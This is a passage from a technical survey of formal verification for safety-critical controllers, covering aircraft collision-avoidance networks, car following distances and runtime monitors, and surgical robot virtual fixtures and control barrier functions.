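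The algorithm then runs the network on this rounded state. If the output is "clear of conflict", the predecessor is possible and the search continues from it. If the output is a turn, the aircraft would not have flown straight, so the algorithm discards the predecessor. It tries five networks at each step because the choice of network depends on the advisory before the last one.

The search from a partition ends when no predecessors are left or when it reaches a valid starting state, in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft (10 nautical miles) apart and the system is not yet active. If it reaches one, the chain of predecessors, read forwards, is a run of the rounded system that ends in a collision.

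### What a proof for the rounded system is worth

Bak and Tran prove that the method is sound for the rounded system, meaning that if the search finds no starting state for any partition, no run ends in a collision. A run that ended in a collision would end in one of the partitions. Each backward step would keep the state that the run had passed through, so the search would eventually reach the run's starting state.

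When the search finds a starting state, the rounding may have caused the collision. Bak and Tran therefore replay the encounter on the original networks without rounding. If the aircraft still collide, they have a real counterexample. If not, they halve one of the grid sizes and search again.

Their completeness theorem states that this process eventually either proves the rounded system safe or finds a collision in the original one. The main argument starts with a small ball of starting states that all lead to a collision through the same sequence of advisories. The resulting collision states also fill a small volume, so a fine enough grid has a whole partition inside it. Every starting state traced back from that partition then leads to a real collision. For collisions that depend on a single exact starting state, the theorem relies on the finite precision of computer numbers, and the refinement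 could take impractically long.

The theorem does not guarantee a proof for the original networks, because the process may stop when the rounded system is safe even though the original system, which receives slightly different numbers, can still have a collision. One remedy is to fly the rounded system. Bak and Tran suggest that this would usually reduce performance slightly but could make certification easier, since a network with rounded inputs behaves like a large lookup table.

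Another gap is that the model checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft closing head-on at 2,000 ft/s cross the 1,000 ft danger zone in half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran point out that established methods could cover the time between checks by enlarging the sets.

### Collisions despite perfect sensors

The attempt to prove the whole operating range safe failed quickly. The search usually found a counterexample in less than a minute, and when Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks, the collision still happened.

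In one case, the networks advise a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the equipped aircraft is too slow to get out of the way in time. A longer range might help, though the developers would probably have to retrain the networks.

In another case, the intruder approaches from behind while the equipped aircraft is moving away from the intruder's path. The system advises a turn that takes the equipped aircraft back into danger, and the two aircraft collide. Developers often judge collision avoidance systems by comparing the number of near collisions in many simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well by this measure and still cause collisions that would not have happened without it.

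A third counterexample points to a flaw in how the networks receive their inputs. The intruder flies slowly, at 390.1 ft/s, and the encounter lasts 159 s. A few seconds before the collision, the advice changes from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the equipped aircraft, and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values describe the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

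Many of the counterexamples involved a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran looked for conditions under which the system is safe. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for equipped aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. These conditions are narrow, because 1,000 ft/s (about 1,100 km/h) is faster than airliners cruise. They also found a collision in the original system at 964.1 ft/s, just below the proven range.

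Random simulation found far fewer of these cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions, with starting states drawn evenly from the whole operating range, and repeated each batch 100 times. With both aircraft at the same height, a batch contained 17.07 unsafe runs on average. With the vertical gap closing, the average was 0.07, because the aircraft must also reach the same height at the wrong moment. (Like the percentages for the airliner table, these are not collision rates for actual flights.)

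The simulations mostly found encounters between a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder. When the two aircraft were at the same height, the equipped aircraft averaged 133.4 ft/s in the unsafe runs and the intruder 997.8 ft/s. The fastest equipped aircraft in a same-height collision was flying at 452.3 ft/s across 150 million runs, whereas the backward search found a collision at 881.6 ft/s. When the vertical gap was closing, the fastest equipped aircraft in a simulated collision was flying at 343.0 ft/s, compared with 964.1 ft/s in the case above.

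These results do not show that ACAS Xu as it exists today is unsafe. The networks were prototypes, and the table they approximated was an early version. Bak and Tran did not run the same search on the table, so a collision may come from an error in the networks or from advice the networks copied correctly from the table.

Other networks have passed a closed-loop analysis. Julian and Kochenderfer proved the safety of networks for two simplified systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, its counterpart for turns. Their forward analysis over-approximated both the networks' outputs and the aircraft's motion, so the guarantee applies to the networks without rounding. However, HorizontalCAS has fixed speeds of 200 and 185 ft/s. Bak and Tran report that a forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, they used their own method to prove the rounded version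 of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in 60.6 s.

### From a proved envelope to a specification

Checking a network's inputs and outputs can prove safety if someone first works out from the physics which outputs are safe in each state. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turned this idea into a general method called VerSAILLE. It begins with a control envelope, a controller model that specifies which actions are permitted in each state but not which of them to take. The safe regions for the airliner table define such an envelope.

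For example, suppose the car approaching an obstacle has a controller that acts at least once a second and can brake at 5 m/s². An envelope could always permit full braking, and permit coasting only if d ≥ v + v²/10, where d is the distance to the obstacle and v the speed. At 20 m/s, the car may coast if it has at least 60 m left. The invariant is d ≥ v²/10, which means the car can still stop in time. Braking preserves this invariant, and so does coasting, since coasting for up to a second from 60 m leaves at least the 40 m needed to stop.

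A neural network now makes the choice of action that the envelope left open. ModelPlex, an existing technique, derives a formula that holds for a state and action exactly when the envelope permits that action in that state. The specification requires the network's output to satisfy this formula in every state where the invariant holds. For instance, the network must not let the car coast at 20 m/s when the distance is between 40 and 60 m.

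A verification tool can check this on the network alone by searching for a state in which the invariant holds but the output is forbidden. Teuber and colleagues prove that if no such state exists, the system with the network inherits the envelope's safety guarantee. The guarantee has no time limit because every permitted action preserves the invariant. Most tools that analyse networks in closed loop cover only a fixed period, often just seconds.

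The specification contains terms such as v², but efficient tools for verifying neural networks accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, which encloses each curve between straight segments and splits the problem into linear pieces that existing tools can handle. The enclosure can cause false alarms, which Mosaic removes by using an exact solver to check the original curved condition around each counterexample. The solver doesn't have to deal with the full network, because a network whose units only add up inputs and cut off negative values acts as a single linear function in a region around any counterexample. For the aircraft example, rewriting the specification naively could produce up to 39 trillion separate problems, while Mosaic produces about 19,000.

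The team applied both methods to networks that give vertical advice, using the envelope that Jeannin and colleagues had proved. Each previous advisory has its own network of 270 units. The analysis covers intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below the equipped aircraft and 6 to 40 s away, but excludes "clear of conflict".

| Previous advisory | Result | Running time | Unsafe regions |
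|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 h | None |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 h | None |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.45 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 5.18 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.05 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.89 h | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 3.66 h | 5,259 |
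| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 4.45 h | 7,846 |

Two of the eight networks passed. This does not make the whole system safe, because a different network takes over when the advisory changes. Even these two failed when Teuber and colleagues allowed the intruder to climb or descend. The result for "do not climb" also required the exact solver, because the linear approximation alone had raised false alarms.

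In one counterexample, the pilot has been told to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, and the network then switches to a descent advisory. The aircraft have a near mid-air collision 6 s later that better advice would have avoided. Some of the listed regions may be less serious because, as with the airliner table, a later advisory might still prevent the collision.

For the six networks that failed, the list of unsafe regions is exhaustive within the range analysed. Developers can use it to retrain a network or to decide where a fallback controller should take over. Bak and Tran's method finds individual collisions and does not need an envelope. VerSAILLE needs an envelope already proved safe, but it analyses the network itself. Teuber and colleagues object that the rounding in Bak and Tran's method means verifying a substitute for the network.

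They also trained a network to steer an airship in gusty wind. It performed very well in tests with random gusts, but the analysis showed that it was unsafe in large parts of its input range. The failures required unlikely winds that had not occurred in the tests.

### What the tools could settle in 2026

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition runs tools on a common set of problems every year. For each problem, the tool has to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results.

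The ACAS Xu benchmark, one of several, has 186 problems, each with a time limit of 116 s. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. One of the three was Vibecheck, which Bak and a colleague built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code. The problems are still the sanity checks on single networks described above, so solving them all does not show that the aircraft avoid collisions.

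The cersyve benchmark comes closer to that question. It combines a controller, the machine's motion and a safety certificate into a single network. The certificate marks out a set of states that the machine should never leave, and the tool must check it over the whole range of states. Three tools settled all 12 problems, but the networks are small, with 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

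Verification tools can handle much larger networks when the question is narrower. One tool settled all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, where each problem concerned limited changes to the pixels of one picture. VerSAILLE, by contrast, had to cover every encounter in its range, and the aircraft networks, with 270 units, were the largest that Teuber and colleagues had managed.

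The competition also included a new cruise-control benchmark with 50 problems. Ladner and colleagues do not give the size of its network. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled all 50, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Two other tools settled 49 and reported 17 counterexamples each, so at least one problem has both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. Rounding errors may explain this. Under the rules, a counterexample that violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001 earns full points but does not refute another tool's proof.

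In the main part of the competition, the organisers counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and 58 for a revised version of nnenum, the tool Teuber and colleagues had built their software on. They counted one for α,β-CROWN. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a claim that none exists currently depends on trusting the tool. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to eventually require a proof with every such claim.

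## Keeping distance on the road: how braking, delay and steering decide whether a proof holds

Following another car is harder than stopping for a parked obstacle because the car in front may brake at any moment. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed rules for this and other traffic situations, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). RSS requires that a car never cause a collision, a constraint modelled on the duty of reasonable care in tort law. It does not require that a car never be in a collision, because a car in the middle lane with traffic on every side cannot stop a neighbour from swerving into it, and a car could avoid all such positions only by staying parked. The first of the five RSS rules is not to hit anyone from behind.

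### The minimum following distance

In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The rear car needs time to respond, may be speeding up in the meantime, and then brakes only as hard as it is certain to manage. The cars stay apart if the distance between them is more than

d = vr + ar²/2 + (v + ar)²/2b − u²/2B

Here v is the rear car's speed, r its response time and a its strongest acceleration during that time. The first two terms give the distance it covers before it brakes. Its speed is then v + ar, and the third term is its stopping distance from that speed, where b is the weakest braking it may deliver. The last term is the front car's stopping distance, where u is its speed and B is the hardest braking anyone expects of it. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

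Suppose both cars drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car takes 1 s to respond, accelerates at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. In the worst case, the rear car covers 31 m during its response, reaches 32 m/s and needs another 1,024/8 = 128 m to stop, or 159 m in all. The front car can stop in 900/16 = 56.25 m. The minimum safe distance is the difference, 102.75 m.

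| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 102.75 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79.1 m |
| No acceleration during the response | 86.25 m |
| Rear car may brake at only 3 m/s² | 145.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 114 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 159 m |

The rear car's braking affects the required distance most. Reducing it by 1 m/s² adds 43 m, while increasing the front car's braking by 2 m/s² adds only 11 m. Because the formula uses symbols, an engineer can also solve it for the response time or braking that a given distance allows. A car that keeps 110 m stays safe with a response time of up to 1.15 s, or with brakes that deliver only 3.8 m/s², but not with both at once. A test drive with one set of brakes and one response time would not reveal these limits.

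The proof assumes that the front car, which the rear car does not control, will not brake harder than B. If it does, the proof no longer applies. An infinite B would be safest, but the rear car would then have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because normal traffic could not flow, and they want regulators to set the values.

The derivation also requires b to be smaller than B. Suppose the front vehicle is a lorry that brakes at no more than 5 m/s², and the car behind it can always brake at 8 m/s². With the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a distance of 5 m. But the car would hit the lorry while both were still moving, because the gap would shrink by 11.7 m before their speeds matched. The formula compares only the positions at the start and after both have stopped, which is enough only when the front vehicle can brake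 harder.

RSS calls a situation dangerous when the distance is below the minimum. The rear car must then accelerate at no more than a during the response time, and afterwards brake at b or more until the danger has passed or it has stopped. The proof that the rear car never hits the front car uses induction over time, so it covers trips of any length. Each dangerous period begins at the minimum distance, which leaves enough room for this response, so the period ends without a collision and the same argument applies to the next one.

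A car in a queue can obey the strictest limit that any neighbour places on its acceleration, because the rules never require it to speed up when another car approaches fast from behind. If they did, it might have to accelerate and brake at the same time. When cars meet head-on, RSS makes both responsible for braking. In the example each would need 159 m, so the minimum distance rises to 318 m. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in the formal verification of RSS, has a separate safety theorem for each direction.

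### A cruise controller and its invariant

A cruise controller makes a new decision every fraction of a second, and the proof has to hold for any number of decisions. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) models two cars in a single lane. The controlled car checks its surroundings at irregular intervals that never exceed a fixed limit. The other car may change its acceleration at any time, within its physical limits.

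Their invariant for the rear car requires that the cars have not collided, and that they would still be apart if both braked to a halt now, the front car at B and the rear car at b. The second part can be written as a margin that must stay positive:

m = d − v²/2b + u²/2B

Here d is the current distance. While the rear car brakes at b, the margin changes at the rate u(1 + f/B), where f is the front car's acceleration. The front car cannot brake harder than B, so f is at least −B and the margin never shrinks. Braking therefore preserves the invariant.

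Actions other than braking can use up the margin before the next decision, so the controller has to look ahead. With the numbers above and at least one decision per second, it may accelerate at 2 m/s² if the distance is more than 102.75 m, which is again the RSS distance, and coast if it is more than 86.25 m. Braking is always allowed, but it is certain to prevent a collision only if the distance is more than 56.25 m. At shorter distances, a car whose brakes deliver only 4 m/s² cannot avoid a crash if the front car brakes fully, so the theorem excludes those starting states. Even when the car is braking at 6 m/s², the controller may count on only 4 m/s².

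Prebet and colleagues also proved safety when the controlled car is in front and has to get away from a car behind it. To an observer moving at the speed limit, a car accelerating to the limit appears to be braking to a stop, so the same argument works in reverse. KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, checked each of the two safety proofs in about 15 s.

### Checking each action on the road

These proofs concern a model of the controller, but the software in a real car may be a neural network or thousands of lines of code that nobody has proved anything about. ModelPlex partly addresses this problem. It turned the proved envelope for aircraft into a formula that serves as a specification for neural networks. A car can evaluate the same kind of formula while driving, as a monitor that checks each decision.

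Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe AI for CPS*, give the monitor for a car approaching a stationary obstacle. It accepts full acceleration if the car could accelerate until the next decision and still stop in time, even with the worst disturbance the model allows. It accepts full braking if the car is still far enough away to stop. It also checks that the software has not altered quantities it does not control, such as the obstacle's position.

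Suppose the distance in the cruise-control example is 95 m and the software commands an acceleration of 2 m/s². The monitor rejects the command because 95 m is less than the required 102.75 m, and a simple fallback controller brakes instead. If the software had commanded coasting, the monitor would have allowed it.

A second monitor checks whether the car moves as the model predicts. If the car orders braking at 4 m/s², its speed should fall from 30 to at most 26 m/s within a second. If the sensors report 27 m/s, the brakes are weaker than the model assumes and the theorem no longer applies. A monitor can detect this but cannot restore the guarantee. Fulton and Platzer add that monitors can raise false alarms if simplifications in their derivation make them stricter than necessary.

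Cautious assumptions make a monitor intervene more often than necessary. If a car is assumed to brake at only 3 m/s², it has to stay 145.4 m back, even if its brakes are much better. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) designed monitors that start with cautious limits and relax them as measurements come in. One of their examples is a train whose actual acceleration differs from the commanded one in an unknown way. Their proof requires that better knowledge never makes a safe state unsafe. Because the measurements are noisy, the guarantee holds only with a stated probability.

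### A network that had not learned to brake

Prebet and colleagues tested their proof on neural networks in highway-env, a driving simulator used in a shared case study. The case study's written specification lets the network brake, do nothing or accelerate. In the networks supplied with it, however, "brake" only lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. If a car is driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, this action lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car still speeds up. The proof did not apply to such a car, so they trained a new network that controls the acceleration directly.

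They checked it with VerSAILLE, the method already applied to the aircraft networks. Their tool found 14,917 regions of unsafe behaviour in 3.6 hours. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes with the simulator's ordinary front car. Braking would have avoided all 538. When the front car made an emergency stop, the simulations produced 3,593 crashes.

Next, they drew 1,000 starting states from which a collision was avoidable and had the front car brake hard. The car controlled by the network crashed in 996 of them. With a ModelPlex monitor it never crashed, whether the monitor replaced a forbidden action with braking or chose the permitted action the network ranked highest.

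Prebet and colleagues blame the training. The simulated cars, which follow a model that physicists developed to study traffic jams, rarely brake sharply. The simulator also gave the network's car full braking power every time, although the specification allows for weaker braking. The network could therefore earn high scores without learning to leave enough room.

A second network was trained with much more frequent emergency stops, and most of its training runs started from states in which a crash was avoidable. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car. Verification still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking front car and 4,852 with an ordinary one. The test runs missed these failures because they did not sample the starting states that led to them.

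In 221 cases, the car crashed in the simulator even when it made an emergency stop from a state that is safe according to the theorem. These crashes happened because the simulator advances the cars in small time steps, which can make the computed braking distance too long, as in the reachable-set calculation. With finer steps these crashes disappeared, but nearly all the crashes under the network's control remained. Prebet and colleagues concluded that highway-env in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They admit that when a model and a simulator disagree, the error may be in the model. Here they could use a written specification to decide which was wrong, but other projects may not have one.

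### Proofs that succeed for the wrong reason

A prover can also accept a dangerous controller. In *On proving that an unsafe controller is not proven safe* (2024), Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology and the Gothenburg company Zenseact describe two ways this happens.

In the first example, a car has to stop before an obstacle. No controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of a moving car, so the model assumes the obstacle is always at least a braking distance away. The example's controller is faulty because it checks only whether the car could hit the obstacle before the next decision, and ignores the distance the car will need to stop afterwards.

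Suppose the car is standing 1 m from the obstacle, can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 3 m/s², and its controller makes a decision once a second. Full acceleration would take the car only 1 m forward before the next decision, so the controller allows it to accelerate. The car accelerates at 1.8 m/s², covers 0.9 m and reaches 1.8 m/s. It now needs 0.54 m to stop but has only 0.1 m left, so on a real road it would crash.

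The model applies its assumption about the obstacle again in every round, so the obstacle now has to be at least 0.54 m away. The model discards every run in which the obstacle has not moved. In the remaining runs the obstacle moves out of the way, and KeYmaera X correctly proves that the car never passes it. A monitor on the road would detect that the obstacle had not moved, but only once the car was too close to stop.

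Selvaraj and colleagues propose an additional proof obligation. In every state that the invariant allows, the environment must be free to leave the obstacle where it is. The invariant used in the faulty proof, "the car has not passed the obstacle", fails this check because it allows a state in which the car is moving at 1.8 m/s with 0.1 m left. The stronger invariant "the car can still stop in time" passes, but the faulty controller does not preserve it, so the proof correctly fails. A correct controller would account for the stopping distance and accelerate only if at least 1 + 4/6 = 1.67 m remained.

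The second error comes from assuming too much about the rest of the car. A separate program does the ordinary driving, and the safety controller intervenes only when necessary. Suppose the model assumes that the driving program never outputs an acceleration that would take the car further than its braking distance before the next decision. Together with the assumption about the obstacle, this guarantees that the car never passes the obstacle, so the proof would succeed whatever the safety controller did.

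To check for this error, one removes the safety controller from the model and proves that the system can then violate the invariant. If it cannot, the original proof has not tested the controller. The usual precaution against vacuous results, showing that at least one run exists, catches neither error, because both models have plenty of runs but lack the difficult ones. Selvaraj and colleagues also applied both checks to an older verified model of the European Train Control System, which passed.

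### Paths that the steering can follow

On a bend, the car also has to follow a path, and its steering limits how tightly and how quickly it can turn. In a common simplified model, the heading changes at the rate v tan(δ)/W, where v is the speed, δ the angle of the front wheels and W the distance between the axles. A car with W = 3 m and a maximum wheel angle of 30 degrees has a minimum turning radius of 5.2 m. If the wheels turn at 15 degrees per second, they need 2 s to go from straight ahead to 30 degrees, and a car at 5 m/s travels 10 m in that time. If the path goes directly from a straight line into a tight bend, the car will run wide, even though the planned path clears all obstacles and the steering is working as designed.

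Faults in how components interact are hard to find by test driving. Alice, an autonomous Ford built at Caltech, took part in the 2007 DARPA Urban Challenge, a competition for driverless vehicles in city traffic. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013), in *Safety-Critical Systems*, report that one of its defects went undetected through more than 300 miles of test driving and first appeared in the competition, during a left turn.

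The Caltech team then analysed the planner and the controller as one system. *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems* (2008) introduces models in which the controller acts at roughly regular intervals, while new instructions can arrive at any moment in between. This matters because the planner may replace the path just after the controller has set the steering, which then stays fixed until the next control action. To prove that the vehicle never leaves a safe region, the method combines a condition on the direction of motion at the region's edge with the limit on the time between control actions. *Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, presents a longer version.

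The team used the proof to derive geometric properties of the paths that the controller can follow safely. The planner must produce paths with these properties. For the car above, this requirement would have to limit how much a path may bend within the distance the car covers while its wheels turn. A path that exceeds the limit violates an assumption of the controller's proof.

*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* examines steering in Autoware, which runs on real vehicles. Autoware's controller steers towards a series of points along a planned path, each with a target speed. Its code was too complicated to prove anything about, so the study uses a simpler model that allows any steering and acceleration within certain limits. The safety theorem shows that the car stays within a narrow band around the arc to the next point and that its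 speed is within a given range when it arrives. A second theorem shows that the car can reach the point, but neither theorem covers collisions.

The study then checked recordings of simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo to see whether Autoware stayed within the model's limits. With tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed, Autoware stayed within the limits and reached the point in 83.9 per cent of roughly 2,700 short stretches in a simple simulator, and in 77.3 per cent of about 2,000 in a more detailed one. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the figures fell to 63.9 and 43.7 per cent.

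Every stretch that stayed within the limits reached its point, at every tolerance. The theorem about reaching the point shows only that some suitable sequence of control actions exists, and Autoware might have chosen another, so this result is evidence about Autoware that the proof alone could not supply. Stretches outside the limits have no guarantee, although a few still reached their points. The check ran after the drives, so it could not correct the car. Some drives in the detailed simulator failed before reaching their destination, mostly on bends with a radius under 5 m. The cause is still unclear, and the percentages exclude these drives.

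## A surgical robot with several boundaries to respect at once

A surgical tool at the base of the skull has nerves and brain tissue on several sides, so every movement has to satisfy several constraints at once, whereas the car in most of the road proofs has only one obstacle to keep clear of.

A virtual fixture is a software boundary that guides a surgical robot or keeps it out of a region. *Collaborative Drill Alignment in Surgical Robotics* (2025) describes a fixture that holds a drill to a chosen axis while the surgeon controls its motion along that axis. Protective fixtures stop the tool at the edge of a region, even if the surgeon keeps pushing.

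Kouskoulas, Renshaw and colleagues (2013), in *Certifying the Safe Design of a Virtual Fixture Control Algorithm*, examined a protective fixture on an experimental robot for skull-base surgery. The surgeon and the robot both hold the tool. The robot measures the force of her hand and converts it into a velocity, so the tool moves faster when she pushes harder. Before the operation, she marks out the permitted volume with planes. Each plane has a slow zone of thickness D in front of it, where the tool meets growing resistance.

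An early version of the controller multiplied the whole velocity by a factor that fell to zero at the plane. It kept the tool inside the volume in experiments, but near a plane it slowed movement in every direction, even away from the plane. The designers therefore wrote a new rule that reduces only the part of the velocity perpendicular to the plane:

new velocity = v − (1 − d/D)(v·n)n

Here v is the velocity, d the distance to the plane, and n an arrow of length 1 that points from the plane into the permitted volume. The product v·n is the speed in that direction, which is negative when the tool approaches the plane. Halfway through the slow zone, the rule removes half the approach speed, and at the plane it removes all of it. If there are several planes, the controller applies the rule for each in turn, starting from the velocity the previous step produced. The designers had noticed an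 irregularity where planes meet at acute angles, but did not know whether it mattered in practice.

### A corner the tool can slip through

A tool that starts on the permitted side of every plane must stay there, whatever the surgeon does. Kouskoulas and colleagues first proved this in KeYmaera for one plane in two dimensions, with a controller that reacts instantly. They could not extend this model to an arbitrary number of planes because the controller would have had to go through the whole list of planes at every instant, which the logic does not allow and no computer could do.

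They therefore added the robot's real response time of up to 18.2 ms. A tool moving at 100 mm/s covers 1.8 mm in that time, so it could cross a slow zone 1 mm thick before the controller reacts. They redesigned the controller to predict the tool's path until the next decision and slow it enough in advance. They proved this version is safe for one plane.

The proof failed when there were several planes, and the attempt produced a counterexample in which two planes meet at an acute angle and partly face each other.

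Suppose one plane is a horizontal floor and the other rises from its left edge at 60 degrees, leaning over the floor. The surgeon slides the tool left along the floor at 10 mm/s, into the corner. The tool approaches the slanted plane at 8.66 mm/s, and the original rule subtracts all of that speed when the tool reaches the plane. This leaves a velocity of 2.5 mm/s to the left and 4.33 mm/s downwards, into the floor. The rule for the floor then removes the downward part, but the tool still moves left at 2.5 mm/s, through the slanted plane. The slow zone does not prevent this, because the leftward speed never drops below 2.5 mm/s on the way into the corner. A faster computer would not prevent it, since the example involves no delay.

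Kouskoulas and colleagues describe their proof that the algorithm is unsafe as informal. The prover produced the counterexample, but they argued by hand that it applies to any algorithm that corrects for the planes in this way.

Standing still satisfies both constraints in this corner, so they do not conflict. The controller violates one anyway because each correction can undo the one before.

### What the redesigned controller guarantees

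The final design goes back to multiplying the whole velocity by a single factor. The controller calculates the factor each plane requires and uses the smallest. A smaller factor reduces the approach speed to every plane, so protecting one plane cannot endanger another. In the corner above, the factor is zero and the tool stops. The tool can still move freely away from the planes.

The safety theorem covers any number of planes, in any position and at any angle, in three dimensions. The team could have proved safety for three planes in differential dynamic logic, but a surgeon who added a fourth would have needed a new proof. They therefore used quantified differential dynamic logic, an extension that can express properties of every plane in a list of unspecified length. The proof has 156,024 steps, and a laptop took 70 minutes to check it.

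The model represents the boundaries as planes that do not move, and it tracks only the tip of the tool. It also assumes that the surgeon's force changes at a constant rate between decisions and that this rate is available to the controller. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where the surgeon's hand jerks during the 18 ms between decisions.

Because real anatomy is curved, Li, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots*, built fixtures from a surface of almost a million triangles, which their system could process 180 times a second. In skull-cutting experiments, the fixtures made the cuts more accurate in path and depth. These experiments do not prove that the tool always stays outside the surface.

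### Control barrier functions

Engineers can also design the controller to account for all the boundaries at once when it chooses a command. For each boundary, they define a control barrier function h, which is positive inside the permitted area and zero at its edge. The command must keep the rate of change of every h at or above −h. If h is the distance in millimetres, a tool 3 mm from the boundary may approach at up to 3 mm/s, a tool 1 mm away at up to 1 mm/s, and a tool at the boundary not at all. After t seconds, h is at least e^(−t) times its starting value, so it never becomes negative.

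A program called a safety filter then considers only the commands that satisfy the inequality for every boundary, and chooses the one closest to what the surgeon or another controller requested. In the 60-degree corner, it would stop the tool, because zero is the permitted velocity closest to the one the surgeon requested.

*Dynamic Active Constraints for Surgical Robots using Vector Field Inequalities* (Marinho, Adorno and colleagues, 2018) applies the same kind of inequality to instruments that operate through the nose. The surgeon sees little of these instruments except their tips, so the boundaries also protect against collisions along their shafts. A boundary may move, for example when it surrounds another instrument. If the boundary approaches fast enough, the robot can satisfy the inequality only by retreating.

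Kim, Iturrate and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Ensured Control Framework for Robotic Endoscopic Task Automation*, set a boundary around each tumour in a simulated operation on the digestive tract. The robot had to cut around one tumour without damaging it or its neighbour, although some points on its planned path lay inside the boundaries. The robot stayed outside the boundaries in all three scenarios. Kim and colleagues assume that some positions are outside all the boundaries at once. But when boundaries move, a tool can be outside all of them and still have no permitted command.

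### Two walls closing in

Consider a point on a line between two walls. The walls move towards each other at 1 mm/s each, and the controller chooses the point's speed u, with positive values to the right. The distance to the left wall, h₁, changes at the rate u − 1, and the distance to the right wall, h₂, at the rate −u − 1. Keeping these rates at or above −h₁ and −h₂ requires

u ≥ 1 − h₁ and u ≤ h₂ − 1

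A command can satisfy both constraints only if 1 − h₁ ≤ h₂ − 1, which means the gap between the walls, h₁ + h₂, must be at least 2.

Suppose the gap is 6 mm at the start and the point is in the middle. Any speed between −2 and 2 mm/s is permitted. If the point stays where it is, the gap shrinks to 2 mm after 2 s, and only u = 0 is still permitted. A moment later no command is permitted, although the point is still almost 1 mm from each wall and would not touch either for another second.

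In this model the collision is unavoidable from the start, and the filter fails before it happens. If the walls had stopped when the gap was 1 mm, the point would have been safe without moving, but the filter would still have failed. The inequalities are stricter than the original constraints, so they can conflict even when those constraints do not.

Designers can adjust this strictness. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses the general condition that the rate of change of h must be at least −αh, where α is a positive number the designer picks. For the closing walls, a command then exists as long as the gap is at least 2/α. With α = 4, the filter works until the gap is 0.5 mm, but the point may approach a wall four times as fast from the same distance. Kim and colleagues warn that an excessive α can break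 the safety guarantee, which depends on the robot correcting errors in its speed quickly enough.

### Limits on speed and force

If the point can move no faster than 0.5 mm/s, a single wall can leave it with no permitted command. At 0.4 mm from the left wall, for example, it has to move right at 0.6 mm/s or more, even if the right wall is far away. Any limit on speed or force removes commands from the range that the barriers leave open, so conflicts begin earlier.

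Limits on acceleration are harder to deal with because a fast vehicle cannot change its speed instantly. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a drone that has to stay within 500 m of two radio stations. It starts 450 m from both and flies away from them at 20.45 m/s. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² forwards or backwards and, at the same time, up to 2 m/s² sideways. At first, many commands satisfy the inequalities for both stations. The ordinary filter lets the drone carry on, and half a second later no command satisfies both. The drone could still satisfy the inequality for either station alone by braking while accelerating sideways towards that station. But the stations are on opposite sides, so accelerating towards one makes the other's inequality harder to satisfy.

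Yang and He calculate the margin that the best available command would leave in the tightest inequality. Their controller predicts this margin half a second ahead for nine possible commands and chooses one that keeps it large enough. With that command, the margin in the example is still positive at the next step.

However, the drone in this example cannot avoid going out of range, because it needs about 105 m to stop and the limit is 51 m away. The inequalities did not show this because they were not designed around the drone's weak brakes. Having a permitted command now, or even half a second from now, therefore does not guarantee having one later.

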